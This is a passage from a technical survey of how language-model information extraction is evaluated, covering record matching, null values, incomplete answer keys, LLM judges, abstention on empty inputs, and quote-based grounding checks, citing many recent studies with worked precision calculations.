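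People agree much more on short lists with clear criteria. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators listed the legal issues in court judgments, about two per judgment, and their F1 against each other was 88.1%. On the same 20 judgments, a language model's precision was 93.3%, and the annotators considered only two of its issues absent. A false positive is much stronger evidence of an error here, because a second annotator would seldom have chosen the item. The model's main fault was omission, and its recall was between 70% and 82% on a larger set of 35 judgments.

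### Pairing records before comparing fields

Records have to be matched to the answer key before they can be scored. If a document lists ten deliveries and a system returns nine, the scorer has to decide which returned delivery corresponds to which real one. Matching by position would fail if the system skipped the first delivery, because every later record would be compared with the wrong one. Position is also unreliable in *HUGO-CS* (2026), a dataset of experiments on cold spray coatings, because neither the people nor the model list the experiments in a fixed order. Its matching method starts with a table of similarities between every experiment in the key and every one the model returned.

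Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026) use optimal one-to-one assignment in their *ExtractBench*, which is separate from the benchmark of the same name by Ferguson and colleagues. They count the fields on which each possible pair of records differs, then use a standard procedure, the Hungarian algorithm, to find the set of pairs with the fewest differences in total.

The total matters because the best partner for one record may be needed for another. Suppose the key and the output each have two deliveries:

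| | Product | Weight | Day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key 1 | flour | 25 kg | Monday |
| Key 2 | sugar | 10 kg | Tuesday |
| Output 1 | flour | 25 kg | Tuesday |
| Output 2 | flour | 25 kg | Monday |

A program that went down the output and gave each record its best remaining partner would pair output 1 with key 1, with one wrong field. It would then pair output 2 with key 2, with all three fields wrong, for a total of four. The optimal assignment pairs output 2 with key 1, where every field matches, and output 1 with key 2, where only the day matches, for a total of two wrong fields.

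Each record can be paired only once, so if a system returns the same delivery twice, the second copy remains unpaired or takes the place of a delivery the system missed. Unpaired output records lower precision, and unpaired key records lower recall. Duplicates therefore lower precision here, unlike in Skill-XL.

However, the assignment can hide what went wrong. Output 1 in the example might be a garbled copy of the flour delivery, with the sugar delivery omitted. The scorer would still treat it as the sugar delivery with the wrong product and weight, and would count the day as correct. When the key and the output have the same number of records, the scorer pairs every record, so it counts an invented record and an omitted one as a single record with mistakes.

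Ferguson and colleagues use a language model to pair the records. The model receives both lists with the criteria for each field and returns the matched pairs, the missed records and the spurious ones. It can leave two records unpaired when they have little in common, and it can recognize a company under another name. But its pairings may be wrong, whereas the algorithm always produces the same score for the same output.

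### Present, null and missing values

Ferguson and colleagues distinguish between fields that have a value, fields that are null (explicitly empty), and fields that are missing from the output. If the answer key has a value and the output lacks the field, the error is an omission. If the answer key has null and the output has a value, the error is a hallucination. If both have values but the output's value is wrong, the error is neither an omission nor a hallucination.

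Without null values in the key, a scorer couldn't distinguish fields the annotators had checked and found empty from fields they had never considered. A single accuracy figure also wouldn't show whether a system was filling blank fields with guesses or leaving out half the values.

Benchmarks score these states differently. Zhang and colleagues treat a missing field as null and count a correct null as a correct answer, for both precision and recall. This properly credits leaving a blank field blank, but it can inflate scores on forms that are mostly blank. If a form has ten fields and only two are filled in, an empty output scores 0.80.

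*From archive to resource* (2026), on extracting data from old study reports, counts correctly empty fields as true negatives, which do not enter precision or recall. The same empty output would have a recall of 0. The paper also counts a wrong value as a false positive but not a false negative, so it lowers precision but not recall. Under the rules of Zhang and colleagues, a wrong value lowers both. F1 scores from the two schemes are not comparable, even for identical outputs.

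Both schemes also depend on the answer key correctly marking which values are absent. If a curator overlooked a date in a report and entered null, a system that finds the date will appear to have hallucinated it.

### Gaps and errors in answer keys

Even careful answer keys have gaps. Gashteovski and colleagues checked their synsets against CaRB's triples and the output of several systems, and reported that very few correct triples were missing from the key. *BenchIEFL* (Lamarche and Langlais, 2024) then examined 50 of the 300 sentences and found at least one missing fact in 26, a false fact in 15, and the same fact in two clusters in 28. In 26 sentences, a system had returned a valid triple that matched nothing in the key, even though the key lists 136,357 triples.

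Part of the disagreement is about what the key should contain. Lamarche and Langlais want it to include simple inferences, such as that Marc's label is Frazzy Frog Music when a sentence mentions a release "on Marc's own label, Frazzy Frog Music". The original key includes almost no inferred facts, and a system that returns them will look worse on a key that leaves them out. When a fact appears in two clusters, a system that returns it once may instead appear to have omitted something.

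Several studies have estimated how many false positives are really correct items missing from the key. *Better Generalizing to Unseen Concepts* (2026) reviewed 104 false positives from a system that labels biomedical passages with concepts, and found that the passage supported 17.3% of them. Most of the others were errors of over-interpretation. Of the 104, 29.8% turned a partial cue into a broader claim, and 26.9% drew an inference that went too far. The sample covered only 20 passages.

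*When Does Better Confidence Improve a Knowledge-Graph Audit?* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar shares for Re-DocRED, a dataset of relations between entities in documents. Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged samples of the relations scored as wrong against the answer key. By their judgments, the documents supported 20.5% of these relations from Qwen3.5-27B and 15.8% of those from GPT-4.1. Counting the supported relations as correct would raise Qwen's precision from 0.42 to 0.54 and GPT-4.1's from 0.31 to 0.42.

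No human checked these judgments, and the two judges agreed only moderately on questions about relations. The judges also attributed about another fifth of the errors to the dataset's conventions. For instance, GPT-4.1 often used a general location relation where the answer key has a relation for administrative areas. Lin and colleagues warn that some of these are still errors by the relation's own definition. A further revision of the dataset, which adds 4,719 relations, raised Qwen's precision by less than a point. But all the additions concern pairs of entities that already had a relation in the key, so they could not have filled most of the gaps the judges reported.

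Some items can't be scored because the answer key does not contain the entities they refer to. This applied to 12.6% of the relations Claude Sonnet 5 returned. Its precision ranges from 0.46 if these relations count as wrong to 0.59 if they count as right, and is 0.53 if the scorer leaves them out.

An answer key may also be incomplete on purpose. In *From Unreliable to Usable*, Qian (2026) had models extract hacker groups, software vulnerabilities and attack techniques from reports on cyberattacks. The key lists only the main items for each attack, with at most two vulnerabilities per report, while one model returned an average of 15 vulnerabilities. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's precision on vulnerabilities was only 0.06, although 99.7% of its false positives appeared in the source report.

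Across all three types, Qian estimates that 65.6% of the false positives were background mentions, such as a vulnerability from an earlier attack. Another 19.9% were relevant to the attack but missing from the answer key, and only 1.2% had no support in the text. The last figure is a lower bound because the check for support was deliberately lenient. Language models labelled the 360 examples behind these estimates. Most of the false positives were like "Excel" in the van driver's list, which was in the advertisement but had nothing to do with the driver, although a precision of 0.06 could easily have been mistaken for massive hallucination.

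Similar shares of the false positives in the biomedical passages and the cyberattack reports were correct items missing from the answer key. The rest were mostly over-interpretations in the passages and background mentions in the reports. There is no general rate for converting false positives into hallucinations, so evaluators who want to report hallucinations have to inspect a sample of the errors in their own evaluation.

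Many teams correct the key when they find such cases. In *Agentic Literature Extraction Augments Targeted Protein Degradation Databases* (2026), two annotators reviewed each record from 22 papers. Where the model's output differed from theirs, the researchers checked the source paper and in a number of cases found that the model was right. They then revised the key and used it to calculate the published scores. This improves the key but also favours the model, since checking only the differences will not find errors that the model and the annotators share. If a second model were scored against the same key, the places where only its output differed from the annotators' would not have been checked.

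Goh and Mueller (2025), in *LLM Structured Output Benchmarks are Riddled with Mistakes*, report that every public benchmark they examined was full of wrong or inconsistent answers. They show examples from datasets of financial news, leases and personal information, but give no error rates. Both write for Cleanlab, which sells software for finding such errors. They removed five categories from the financial dataset, including "Action" and "Sector", because these were too ambiguous to annotate consistently. Some gaps in answer keys evidently come from how the task is defined, and even careful annotators would leave them.

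### Judging support directly from the text

A scorer can do without a key by comparing each returned item with the source. For *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026), a dataset of information from hospital discharge summaries, three doctors read the notes side by side with the extracted items. They needed 171 cases for each section of the summaries to estimate an expected accuracy of 80% to within 6 points, from the usual formula:

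n = 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.06² ≈ 171.

This method avoids false positives that arise only because an annotator left a correct item out of the key. It also fits the definition of an unsupported item better than comparison with a key. But it can't measure recall, because a reviewer who sees only the returned items has no list of what should have been returned. According to Lamarche and Langlais, this is why researchers in open information extraction began to build keys.

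Judging whether a document supports a phrase is also difficult. Wu and colleagues asked crowdworkers to judge this, and to judge whether the phrase resembled one in the answer key. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha for resemblance was 0.74 on KP20k and 0.77 on KPTimes. Alpha for support was 0.63 and 0.56, and it was lower still for phrases that did not occur in the document. Implied items are therefore the hardest to judge, and they are also where gaps make the answer key least reliable.

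The same judgments show that phrases copied from the document can also be unsupported. On KP20k, a method that takes all its phrases from the document had the lowest share of supported phrases, at 69%, compared with 75% for GPT-3.5, which writes its phrases freely. Wu and colleagues suspect that the copying method often cut phrases in the wrong place, as in "hard problem".

Reading every source takes a lot of work, so many evaluations now use a language model as the judge. *GRID* (2026) compares such a judge with three human reviewers on relations extracted from security reports. The judge and reviewers agreed on 80.6% of decisions about whether a returned relation was correct, and on 91.4% of decisions about whether the system had found a relation in the answer key. The reviewers recorded whether they agreed with the model's verdict, which may have made them more inclined to accept it. *Supporting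 System Testing with a Multi-Agent LLM-based Framework for Knowledge Graph Extraction* (2026) reports agreement between a judge and human evaluators using Cohen's kappa, another measure that corrects for chance, with values between 0.72 and 0.80. Some of the disagreements came from the judge's hallucinations.

A judge with about 80% agreement can distort a comparison between systems. Suppose it is wrong about 19.4% of correct items and 19.4% of incorrect ones. A system with a true precision of 0.90 would score 0.9 × 0.806 + 0.1 × 0.194, or 0.74, and one with a true precision of 0.60 would score 0.56. The gap between them would shrink from 30 points to 18. If the judge is more lenient than strict, as the grading model in the WorkRB Challenge was, it will also accept some of the unsupported items that the evaluation was meant to count.

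Overall agreement with people is a poor measure of how well a judge catches rare errors, because a judge that accepts everything will agree with people most of the time if most items are correct. A better test is to plant errors and see how many the judge finds. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025) describes such a test on data extracted for a review of research literature. The model caught one of ten wrong publication dates and one of four random passages inserted into the data. It accepted all 40 cells whose contents the researchers had swapped, and it cited page numbers where two of the random passages supposedly appeared in the source.

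## Returning an item when the text contains none

Many texts given to an extraction system contain nothing it was asked to find. A hospital note may not mention diabetes, and a sentence in a job advertisement may only give the office address. The correct output is then an empty list or a null value, which researchers call abstention. Language models often return an item anyway, and when the item is rare, even a modest rate of such errors can make most of the returned items wrong.

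### Why models fill an empty slot

The most obvious cause is an instruction that assumes there is something to find. Infer-Retrieve-Rank told Llama to "Always return skills", and a form with a required field has a similar effect. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) showed 13 models social media posts with the number of likes and replies but not the text of any reply, then asked how people had reacted. GPT-5.5 made up a reaction in one of 40 trials when it could answer in prose, and in all 40 when it had to fill in required fields. The posts were the same, so the difference must come from the answer format.

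Training data can also lack questions that have no answer. *UniversalNER* (2023) describes a model that learned named-entity recognition from 45,889 ChatGPT outputs. For each passage, ChatGPT listed the entities and their types, and the researchers turned each type into a question about the passage. Because ChatGPT listed only types it had found, every question had an answer. A model trained only on these questions would never see an empty list as the correct response.

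Most tests reward guessing too, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. A typical benchmark gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being correct has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks they list, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so models can keep guessing even after training meant to reduce hallucination.

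The published version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and had an error rate of over three quarters. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors.

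This argument applies only partly to extraction. None of the ten benchmarks tests extraction, where an empty answer can be correct. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a note does not give the patient's smoking status, and the scorer gives a point for a correct null. Returning null earns 0.7 points on average, while a guess earns at most 0.3. Guessing scores better here only if the test leaves out notes with no answer or gives no credit for null. The skill test sets scored with RP@K have this flaw. A model may also carry over a tendency to guess from its general training.

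Scoring programs have also given too much credit for correct empty answers. The original script for InstructUIE, an earlier extraction model, added a placeholder entity called NONE to every passage without entities and included it in F1, so a correct empty answer could count as a correctly extracted entity. *UniversalNER* reports the bug and rescores InstructUIE.

### False positives on empty inputs

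In *Large Language Model Is Not a Good Few-shot Information Extractor*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2023) compared ChatGPT and other large language models with much smaller fine-tuned models. The small models usually did better unless labelled examples were very scarce. To find out why, they grouped candidates, such as stretches of text that might be an entity, by a small model's confidence in its predictions. Having InstructGPT re-rank the small model's top labels improved results for low-confidence candidates but worsened them for high-confidence ones.

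Most of the easy candidates should have had no label. In FewNERD, a dataset of named entities, the easy group had 9.4 unlabelled candidates for every labelled one, and the hard group had 1.3. For events in the ACE05 dataset, the ratios were 44 and 1.4. Ma and colleagues conclude that language models tend to label candidates that should have no label, partly because they hallucinate and partly because they get an item's boundaries wrong. The multiple-choice prompt let the models answer that a candidate belonged to no known type, so they did not have to guess. Ma and colleagues' explanation fits relations less well, because the ratios in the TACREV dataset differed less, at 3.2 and 2.7. All the models tested are long out of date.

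Vargas, González Coene and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of LLaMA fine tuning on hallucinations for name entity extraction*, tested whether models return a value when the text contains none. Their system extracts disability percentages and compensation amounts from Argentine court judgments on traffic accidents. A search step picks the passages the model reads, but it found the right ones only 81% to 83% of the time, so the model regularly received passages without the answer. On a test that used only such passages, the untuned LLaMA-2 7B did very badly, and fine-tuning improved its result by 47.8 percentage points. The 70-billion-parameter version gained only 7.8 points because it made few of these errors before tuning.

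Vargas and colleagues also tried to detect wrong extractions from the model's token probabilities. They took each answer's lowest token probability and looked for a threshold below which the answers were wrong. No threshold worked, because some correct answers had a very low probability and some wrong ones had a high probability.

Returning a value where there is none can also be uncommon. Neuse, Janssen and colleagues (2026), in *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease*, had MedGemma 3, a medical model with 27 billion parameters, fill in a research database from the records of 38 patients. It returned a value where the reference had none in 13 of 1,063 cases, or 1.2%. The 1,063 cases are all the possible combinations of a variable and a value, not just the blanks, so the share of blanks that the model filled was probably higher than 1.2%.

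MedGemma's main weakness was omission. It returned nothing for three of the benchmark's 12 variables, although the reference had values for them. On the other nine, it averaged 85% precision and 79% recall. A low count of filled blanks is less impressive in a model that omits so much, since a model that always returned null would have a count of zero.

### Why rare items have low precision

Suppose 5% of notes mention a condition. A model finds it in 97% of those notes, but also reports it in 10% of the notes that do not mention it. Out of 1,000 notes, it correctly reports the condition in about 48.5 of the 50 that mention it, and wrongly reports it in 95 of the other 950. Its precision is 48.5 / (48.5 + 95), or about 34%. In general,

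precision = s × r / (s × r + f × (1 − r)),

where r is the share of texts that contain the item, s is the sensitivity (the medical name for recall) and f is the false alarm rate. The table keeps s at 97% and f at 10%.

| Share of notes with the condition | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.91 |
| 20% | 0.71 |
| 5% | 0.34 |
| 1% | 0.09 |

The model behaves the same way in every row. Developers who tested it on a set where half the notes mention the condition would badly overestimate its precision on ordinary notes.

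When 5% of notes mention the condition, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to under 0.6% for precision to reach 0.90. Giving up some recall to reduce false alarms can therefore be worthwhile. With a false alarm rate of 1% and recall of 80%, precision would be 0.81, and F1 would rise from 0.50 to 0.80. But the model would miss 10 of the 50 notes that mention the condition, instead of one or two.

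Martin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Language Model Leaderboard for Clinical Note Entity Extraction*, compared open models with a manual chart review of 10,659 adults admitted to a hospital in Calgary. The first two columns below are averages over the conditions they studied. The last two are rough calculations from those averages, per 100 patients who have a condition.

| Model | Sensitivity | Precision | Patients missed | False positives |
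|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.97 | 0.40 | 3 | 146 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.96 | 0.70 | 4 | 41 |
| phi 4 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 19 | 24 |

Replacing the 3B model with the 70B one would avoid over 100 false positives and add only one missed patient. Replacing the 70B model with phi 4, which is between the two in size, would avoid another 17 false positives but add 15 missed patients. A better model can thus reduce false positives with almost no additional omissions, while a more cautious one may miss about one more patient for each false positive it avoids.

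The 3B model's precision of 0.40 is not enough to determine how often it fails to abstain, because that also depends on how common each condition is. If 5% of patients had each condition, the false alarm rate would be about 8%, but if 20% had it, the rate would be about 36%. Some of the false positives may also be conditions that the chart reviewers overlooked. Martin and colleagues found that results varied considerably between conditions, so the average may not reflect the model's performance on any one of them.

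### Permission to return nothing

The simplest remedy is to tell the model that it may return nothing, as the NO_LABEL prompt for skills did. How well this works depends heavily on the model. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* (2026) tested 57 models on classifying made-up microbe species, and allowed "NA" as the answer for unknown ones. GPT-5-nano wrongly classified 0.5% of the made-up species, while Llama 3.2 3B, which also had the low precision in Calgary, wrongly classified 92%.

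*When Confidence Fails* (2026) reports a similar problem with medical multiple-choice questions. When the correct answer was unavailable, GPT-4o chose "insufficient information" in 38% of cases, the highest share of any model tested. Neither experiment involves extraction, and the microbe test depends on what a model knows about real species.

Usman's experiment is closer to extraction because the evidence should be in the supplied text. The table gives the share of trials in which each model invented a public reaction, for a form with required fields and for one that also accepted "insufficient evidence" or null.

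| Model | Without the option | With the option |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 13% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 58% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 100% | 60% |
| Eight smaller open models | 100% | 92–100% |

The option solved the problem for GPT-5.5, barely helped most of the small models, and made Haiku worse. Without the option, Haiku refused to fill in the form and explained why in prose, which would break most software but adds no false data. With it, Haiku usually filled in the form and made up a reaction.

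Another of Usman's tests makes it less likely that the small models simply overlooked the option to abstain. Software forced five of them to follow the form exactly while still allowing them to abstain. In 40 trials each, none abstained on the overall sentiment, the main themes or the sample reaction. Two abstained on the level of controversy, 12 times in all, so those two could produce the abstention value in at least one field.

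A direct instruction not to infer sentiment had mixed results. With prose output, it cut invented reactions from 39% to 4% in an earlier version of the task. With required fields, it made no difference for four of the six models tested, though it stopped phi-4 from inventing anything. The test with required fields had only ten trials per model.

A model that abstains on one task may not abstain on another. Sonnet invented a public reaction in 90% of trials, but it never invented a complaint for a customer whose phone call nobody had transcribed. Usman suggests that, under safety training, attributing invented words to one person may count as more harmful than describing a crowd. The complaint task also asked for a word-for-word quote, which may have made the missing information more obvious.

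It is less clear how many real items a model omits when it is allowed to return nothing. GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models filled in every required field correctly when they had the customer's transcript, so they were not refusing indiscriminately. But they did not have the option to abstain in this check, and the transcript supplied the information directly. A harder test would check whether the option makes models skip values that the text only implies, like "Polish" in the van driver's advertisement.

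Kalai and colleagues tested abstention on SimpleQA by having four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answer each question twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. All four gave fewer wrong answers, but also fewer correct ones.

A prompt can also state how much an error costs. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, with one point for a correct answer, none for abstaining and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for an error. A model with a probability p of being right then expects

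p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. If t is 0.75, an error costs three points. A model that is 70% sure of an item would lose 0.2 points on average by returning it, so it should abstain. Over 100 such items, it would avoid 30 errors and omit 70 correct items. This may be sensible for a drug allergy record, where someone can check the blanks, but not for a broad search. The calculation also assumes that the model can judge its own chances, which the token probabilities in the legal study give some reason to doubt.

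### Asking first whether the item is there

Another approach is to decide first whether the text contains the item, and to extract it only if it does. Ma and colleagues used small fine-tuned models for the first decision. The small models' predictions were final for every candidate they classified with high confidence, including most of those that should have no label. Only the remaining 0.5% to 10% of candidates went to a language model.

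With this first step, and with no examples in the prompt, the system using GPT-4 reached an F1 of 62.4 on FewNERD, 73.8 on TACREV and 66.5 on ACE05. Without it, GPT-4 had to judge every candidate, and the scores fell to 12.5, 59.9 and 5.4. However, the best methods without a language model did about as well as the full system, scoring 62.6, 74.1 and 66.5. Even with worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 added only one to two points to the small models' scores.

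However, the second step can't recover an item that the first has rejected. Suppose a first step recognizes 95% of the notes that mention the condition in the earlier example and wrongly lets through 20% of the others. If the two steps make their errors independently, sensitivity falls from 97% to 92% and the false alarm rate from 10% to 2%. Precision rises from 0.34 to 0.71. In 1,000 notes, the system avoids 76 false positives and misses two or three more real cases. The gain would be smaller if both steps used the same model, because they would probably make many of the same mistakes.

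Real filters can lower recall more than this, as Sun's filter for Chinese job advertisements did. In the bowel disease study, rules skip questions that an earlier answer has made irrelevant, such as questions about cancer for a patient with no history of it. If the model misses a patient's cancer, the rules wrongly skip the later questions. Neuse and colleagues note that clinicians who review the output can't see a value that the system has missed, so human review does little to correct these errors.

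Asking about one type of entity at a time is a milder version of the same idea, since the model can answer each question with an empty list. In *UniversalNER*, a model trained this way had an average F1 3.3 points higher than one trained to return all the types at once. But asking separately requires more calls to the model and gives it more chances to return something for a type that is absent.

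### Training on absent items

*UniversalNER* teaches its model to return an empty list by adding training questions about entity types that ChatGPT did not find in the passage. Average F1 on seven test sets was 31.5 without these questions, 47.7 with absent types picked at random, and 53.4 with common types picked more often. Common types probably work better because they are harder to rule out. Most of the 13,020 types in the data are rare, and a model can easily learn that a rare type such as "pokemon" is absent from a passage about tax law.

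*GLiNER* (2023) reports precision and recall separately for a tagger trained on the same data.

| Share of absent types in training | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 49.3 | 58.1 | 53.3 |
| 50% | 62.3 | 59.7 | 60.9 |
| 75% | 61.1 | 56.5 | 58.6 |

At 50%, the absent types raised precision by 13 points and also raised recall slightly. At 75%, recall was 3.2 points lower than at 50%, and precision was no higher. A moderate number of empty examples therefore seems to do almost no harm to recall, while too many lead to omissions. The best proportion may differ for a generative model.

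The way the researchers chose the absent types also carries a risk. If ChatGPT overlooked a drug in a passage, a question about drugs could enter the training data with an empty list as its answer, which would train the model to omit items that are in the text.

The term "negative instances" can also refer to the words in a sentence that are not part of any entity. In *Rethinking Negative Instances for Generative Named Entity Recognition*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write out the whole sentence and tag every word, including these. When a sentence contains no entities, the model can tag every word as "outside" and so give a full answer without inventing anything.

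Ding and colleagues report that F1 rose from 59.0 to 61.8 in their preliminary experiment, with gains in both precision and recall. The share of missed entities fell from 7.8% to 7.5%. Their three error measures cover missed entities, wrong types and wrong boundaries, but not ordinary words that the model labels as entities. The experiment therefore gives only indirect evidence about false positives on sentences that contain no entities. The longer output also sometimes adds, drops or changes words, so they had to write a program to match it to the original sentence.

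Fine-tuning may reduce false answers even when the training data has no empty examples. Vargas and colleagues removed 259 of 1,120 samples from their training data because the passages did not contain the value, rather than labelling them as empty. They then used discarded passages for the test on which fine-tuning helped so much. The same judgments produced both the training data and these test passages, which may have made the test easier. The fine-tuned models also became more conservative, and Vargas and colleagues warn that a substantial part of the usable information was lost.

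Li and colleagues included sentences without skills when they fine-tuned SRICL, their skill extraction system. As described earlier, precision and recall on SkillSpan were both much higher with fine-tuning than without it. But the comparison removes all fine-tuning at once, including the balanced sampling of skills and the clean-up of lists such as "A/B". It can't show how much the sentences without skills contributed, or whether they caused any omissions that the rest of the training made up for. Finding out would require training a second model on the same data without those sentences.

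## Checking each item against the source text

A model can also return unsupported items from a text that does contain something to extract. It may add a fact from its training, infer too much, or take a value from the wrong passage. If a report on a cyberattack names a hacker group, the model may add from its training the country the group supposedly works for, which the report never mentions. If a clinical note lists metformin and the model returns "type 2 diabetes", it has inferred too much, because doctors also prescribe metformin for polycystic ovary syndrome. If the note says that the patient's mother has diabetes and the model records diabetes for the patient, it has used the wrong passage.

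Searching the report for the country would expose the added fact, but searching the note for "diabetes" would find the word without showing that the diagnosis is the mother's. To catch that error, a check has to take the passage's meaning into account.

### The right kind of value from the wrong passage

*LLM偽針混入テスト* ("LLM false-needle test"; Kanouchi, Fukasawa and colleagues, 2025) measured how easily passages that resemble the right answer mislead a model. It adapted the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which researchers hide a statement in a long text and ask a model to find it. The texts were transcripts of five demonstration sales calls in Japanese. In one version, the model had to copy out every statement in which the customer mentioned a problem at their own company. The researchers planted one to three true answers, such as a remark that the younger salespeople had stopped improving,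 and up to three false ones, such as the salesperson's admission that the product's speech recognition makes mistakes.

For comparison, they ran the same test with statements unrelated to the call, such as one about the secret ingredients of a perfect pizza. The table shows GPT-4o's results.

| Topic of the planted statements | False answers planted | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the call | no | 1.000 | 0.991 |
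| Unrelated to the call | yes | 0.930 | 0.995 |
| Related to the call | no | 0.915 | 0.993 |
| Related to the call | yes | 0.735 | 0.960 |

The usual version of this test reports only recall, which barely changes. Precision falls by more than a quarter between the easiest and hardest conditions, and is lowest, at 0.598, with one true answer and three false ones. Kanouchi and colleagues suggest that the instruction to find "all" the matching statements led the model to keep searching for more. The false answers were real sentences in the transcript, so searching it for the model's quotes would not have caught them.

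GPT-4o is an old model, and Zhang, Jethani and colleagues (2024) tested an even older one, GPT-4, in *Evaluating Large Language Models in extracting cognitive exam dates and scores*. They used ChatGPT running GPT-4 to extract MMSE and CDR cognitive test results from 722 clinical notes. They report that most of its errors were results of a different test, but their MMSE counts are more evenly split, with 17 results from the wrong test, 19 with the wrong date and only 3 that were completely invented. Llama 2 invented 27 results in the same notes.

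ChatGPT's average precision was 0.83 for the MMSE but only 0.48 for the CDR, although recall was similar, at 0.88 and 0.84. Some of this difference is expected because only about 14% of the notes contained a CDR result, and precision usually falls when an item is rare. ChatGPT also sometimes mistook other tests for the CDR. The reviewers made the answer key by correcting ChatGPT's answers, which may have led them to overlook some of its mistakes.

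Newer models seldom invent items in this kind of work, but they still extract items from the wrong passages. In Qian's study of cyberattack reports, for example, most false positives were items mentioned only as background. GPT-6.1-Sol, the most advanced model tested, had a precision of 0.057 on vulnerabilities, no better than the two cheaper models.

Qian also added a sentence to each of 45 reports, mentioning a fake vulnerability and stating that it had nothing to do with the attack. DeepSeek-V4-Flash still linked the vulnerability to the attack in 26.7% of cases, and GLM-5.3-Flash in 4.5%. The large gap between two models of the same class suggests that such errors are avoidable, though Qian did not run this test on GPT-6.1-Sol.

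### Searching for a quote

The simplest check is to have the model quote a supporting passage for every item, then have a program search the source for that quote. If the program does not find it, the system drops the item or sends it to a person for review.

*BatteryLake* (2026), on extracting data about battery experiments, gives the full rule for grounding an item in this way. For each field, the extractor returns a value *v*, a quote *e* and the source *s* that the quote comes from. If *v* is not empty, *e* must occur in *s* and entail *v*. A text search can test whether the quote occurs in the source, but not whether it entails the value.

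Even a search for exact wording can accept a misleading quote. If a note says "no history of diabetes", the search will accept "history of diabetes" as a quote from it.

Jeff Wang (2026), in *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction*, applied this check to traits extracted from short Chinese descriptions of about 410,000 plants and animals. A language model filled in up to 25 traits for each and had to support every value with an exact quote. It left 37% of the 10.8 million slots blank. The search rejected about 1.03 million of the values the model returned, or 15%, because of faulty quotes. The count does not show how many of the rejected values were wrong, so the effect on precision and recall is unknown. A correct value with a slightly altered quote would also have become an omission.

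A search can also fail for technical reasons. When Jeff Wang later searched for the quotes of the accepted values, he could not find 536,231 of them (9.9%). At most 246,041 of these came from a separate summary card that this second search did not cover. Others contained quotation marks, which the database stored with an extra backslash, so the text no longer matched. Counting all of these failures as hallucinations would have badly overestimated the problem.

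The number of correct items lost to an exact search also depends on how accurately the model copies. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer clinical questions with quotes from medical guidelines. A search that allowed for minor formatting differences found all the quotes from Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in the source, but only 69% of those from Claude Haiku 4.5 and 66% of those from GPT-4.1 mini. With either of the smaller models, this search would discard about a third of the quotes, probably including some for correct claims. A search that allowed no differences would discard 55% of Haiku's and 44% of GPT-4.1 mini's.

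A less strict search accepts a quote if enough of it matches. *EvidenT* (2026), on assistants for use inside companies, compares overlapping five-word sequences and requires 70% of them to occur in the source. This kept 91% of the passages, counting those the program had shortened, and left only 0.6% partly unsupported. However, "unsupported" here means an overlap below the same 70% threshold. The 0.6% therefore shows that the filter worked as intended, but is not independent evidence that the remaining passages were right.

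The program should search for the quote, not the item's name, because the name is often a standard term. In one of Qian's examples, the model correctly returned the attack technique "Spearphishing Link" for a report that described a malicious hyperlink in an email attachment. By Qian's strictest measure, the evidence matched for only 24% to 40% of the extractions, depending on the model, mainly because the wording differed in this way.

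### From a quote to a position

Some systems also record where each item begins and ends in the text, so that a reviewer can see it highlighted in context. Asking the model for these positions works badly, and models scored low on character positions in Zhan and colleagues' experiment. When the researchers analyzed the errors, they found that the models had usually identified the right entity and type but miscounted the characters. Most of the wrong positions were only slightly off.

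It is therefore better to have the model return the words and have a program find their position. *FiNERweb* (2025), a collection of multilingual training data, does this with a text search that records the start and end of every exact match. The search takes little compute and always gives the same result, but it can't distinguish between two uses of the same word. If the model returns "Washington" as a person, the program also labels the city of Washington as a person wherever the text mentions it.

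*Retrieval-Augmented Multi-Prompt Ensemble for Minor-Grain Breeding Information Extraction* (2026) avoids this by having the model specify which occurrence it extracted, such as the second "Washington". A program then looks for an exact match. If there is none, it ignores capitalization, then differences in spacing, then punctuation. LangExtract, an open-source library from Google, also links each item to its position in the source and can fall back on approximate matching.

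Looser matching recovers correct items that the model copied inexactly, but it can also accept wrong ones. If a program deletes punctuation before comparing, "1.5 mg" becomes identical to "15 mg", and a tenfold error in a dose passes the check.

*RATE* (Mirhosseini, Aftab and Sheikh, 2025), a system that lists the technologies in research papers, uses a much looser text check. It accepts a phrase if the phrase or its acronym occurs in the text, or if at least three quarters of its main words do. It also accepts any phrase that the extracting model gave a confidence score above 0.95, even if none of its words match. The confidence rule helps keep technologies that the paper describes in other words, but it also lets through any invented technology that scores above 0.95.

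Even when the program finds a quote, the quote may not support the answer. *Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs* (2026) tests this by comparing the passages a model cited from clinical notes with an answer key of the correct passages. In the 379 cases that the model answered, its citations covered 85% of the correct text (recall 0.850), and 86% of the cited text was correct (precision 0.864). The citations were also short, so the model did not reach these scores by citing most of the note.

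### Asking a model whether the text supports the item

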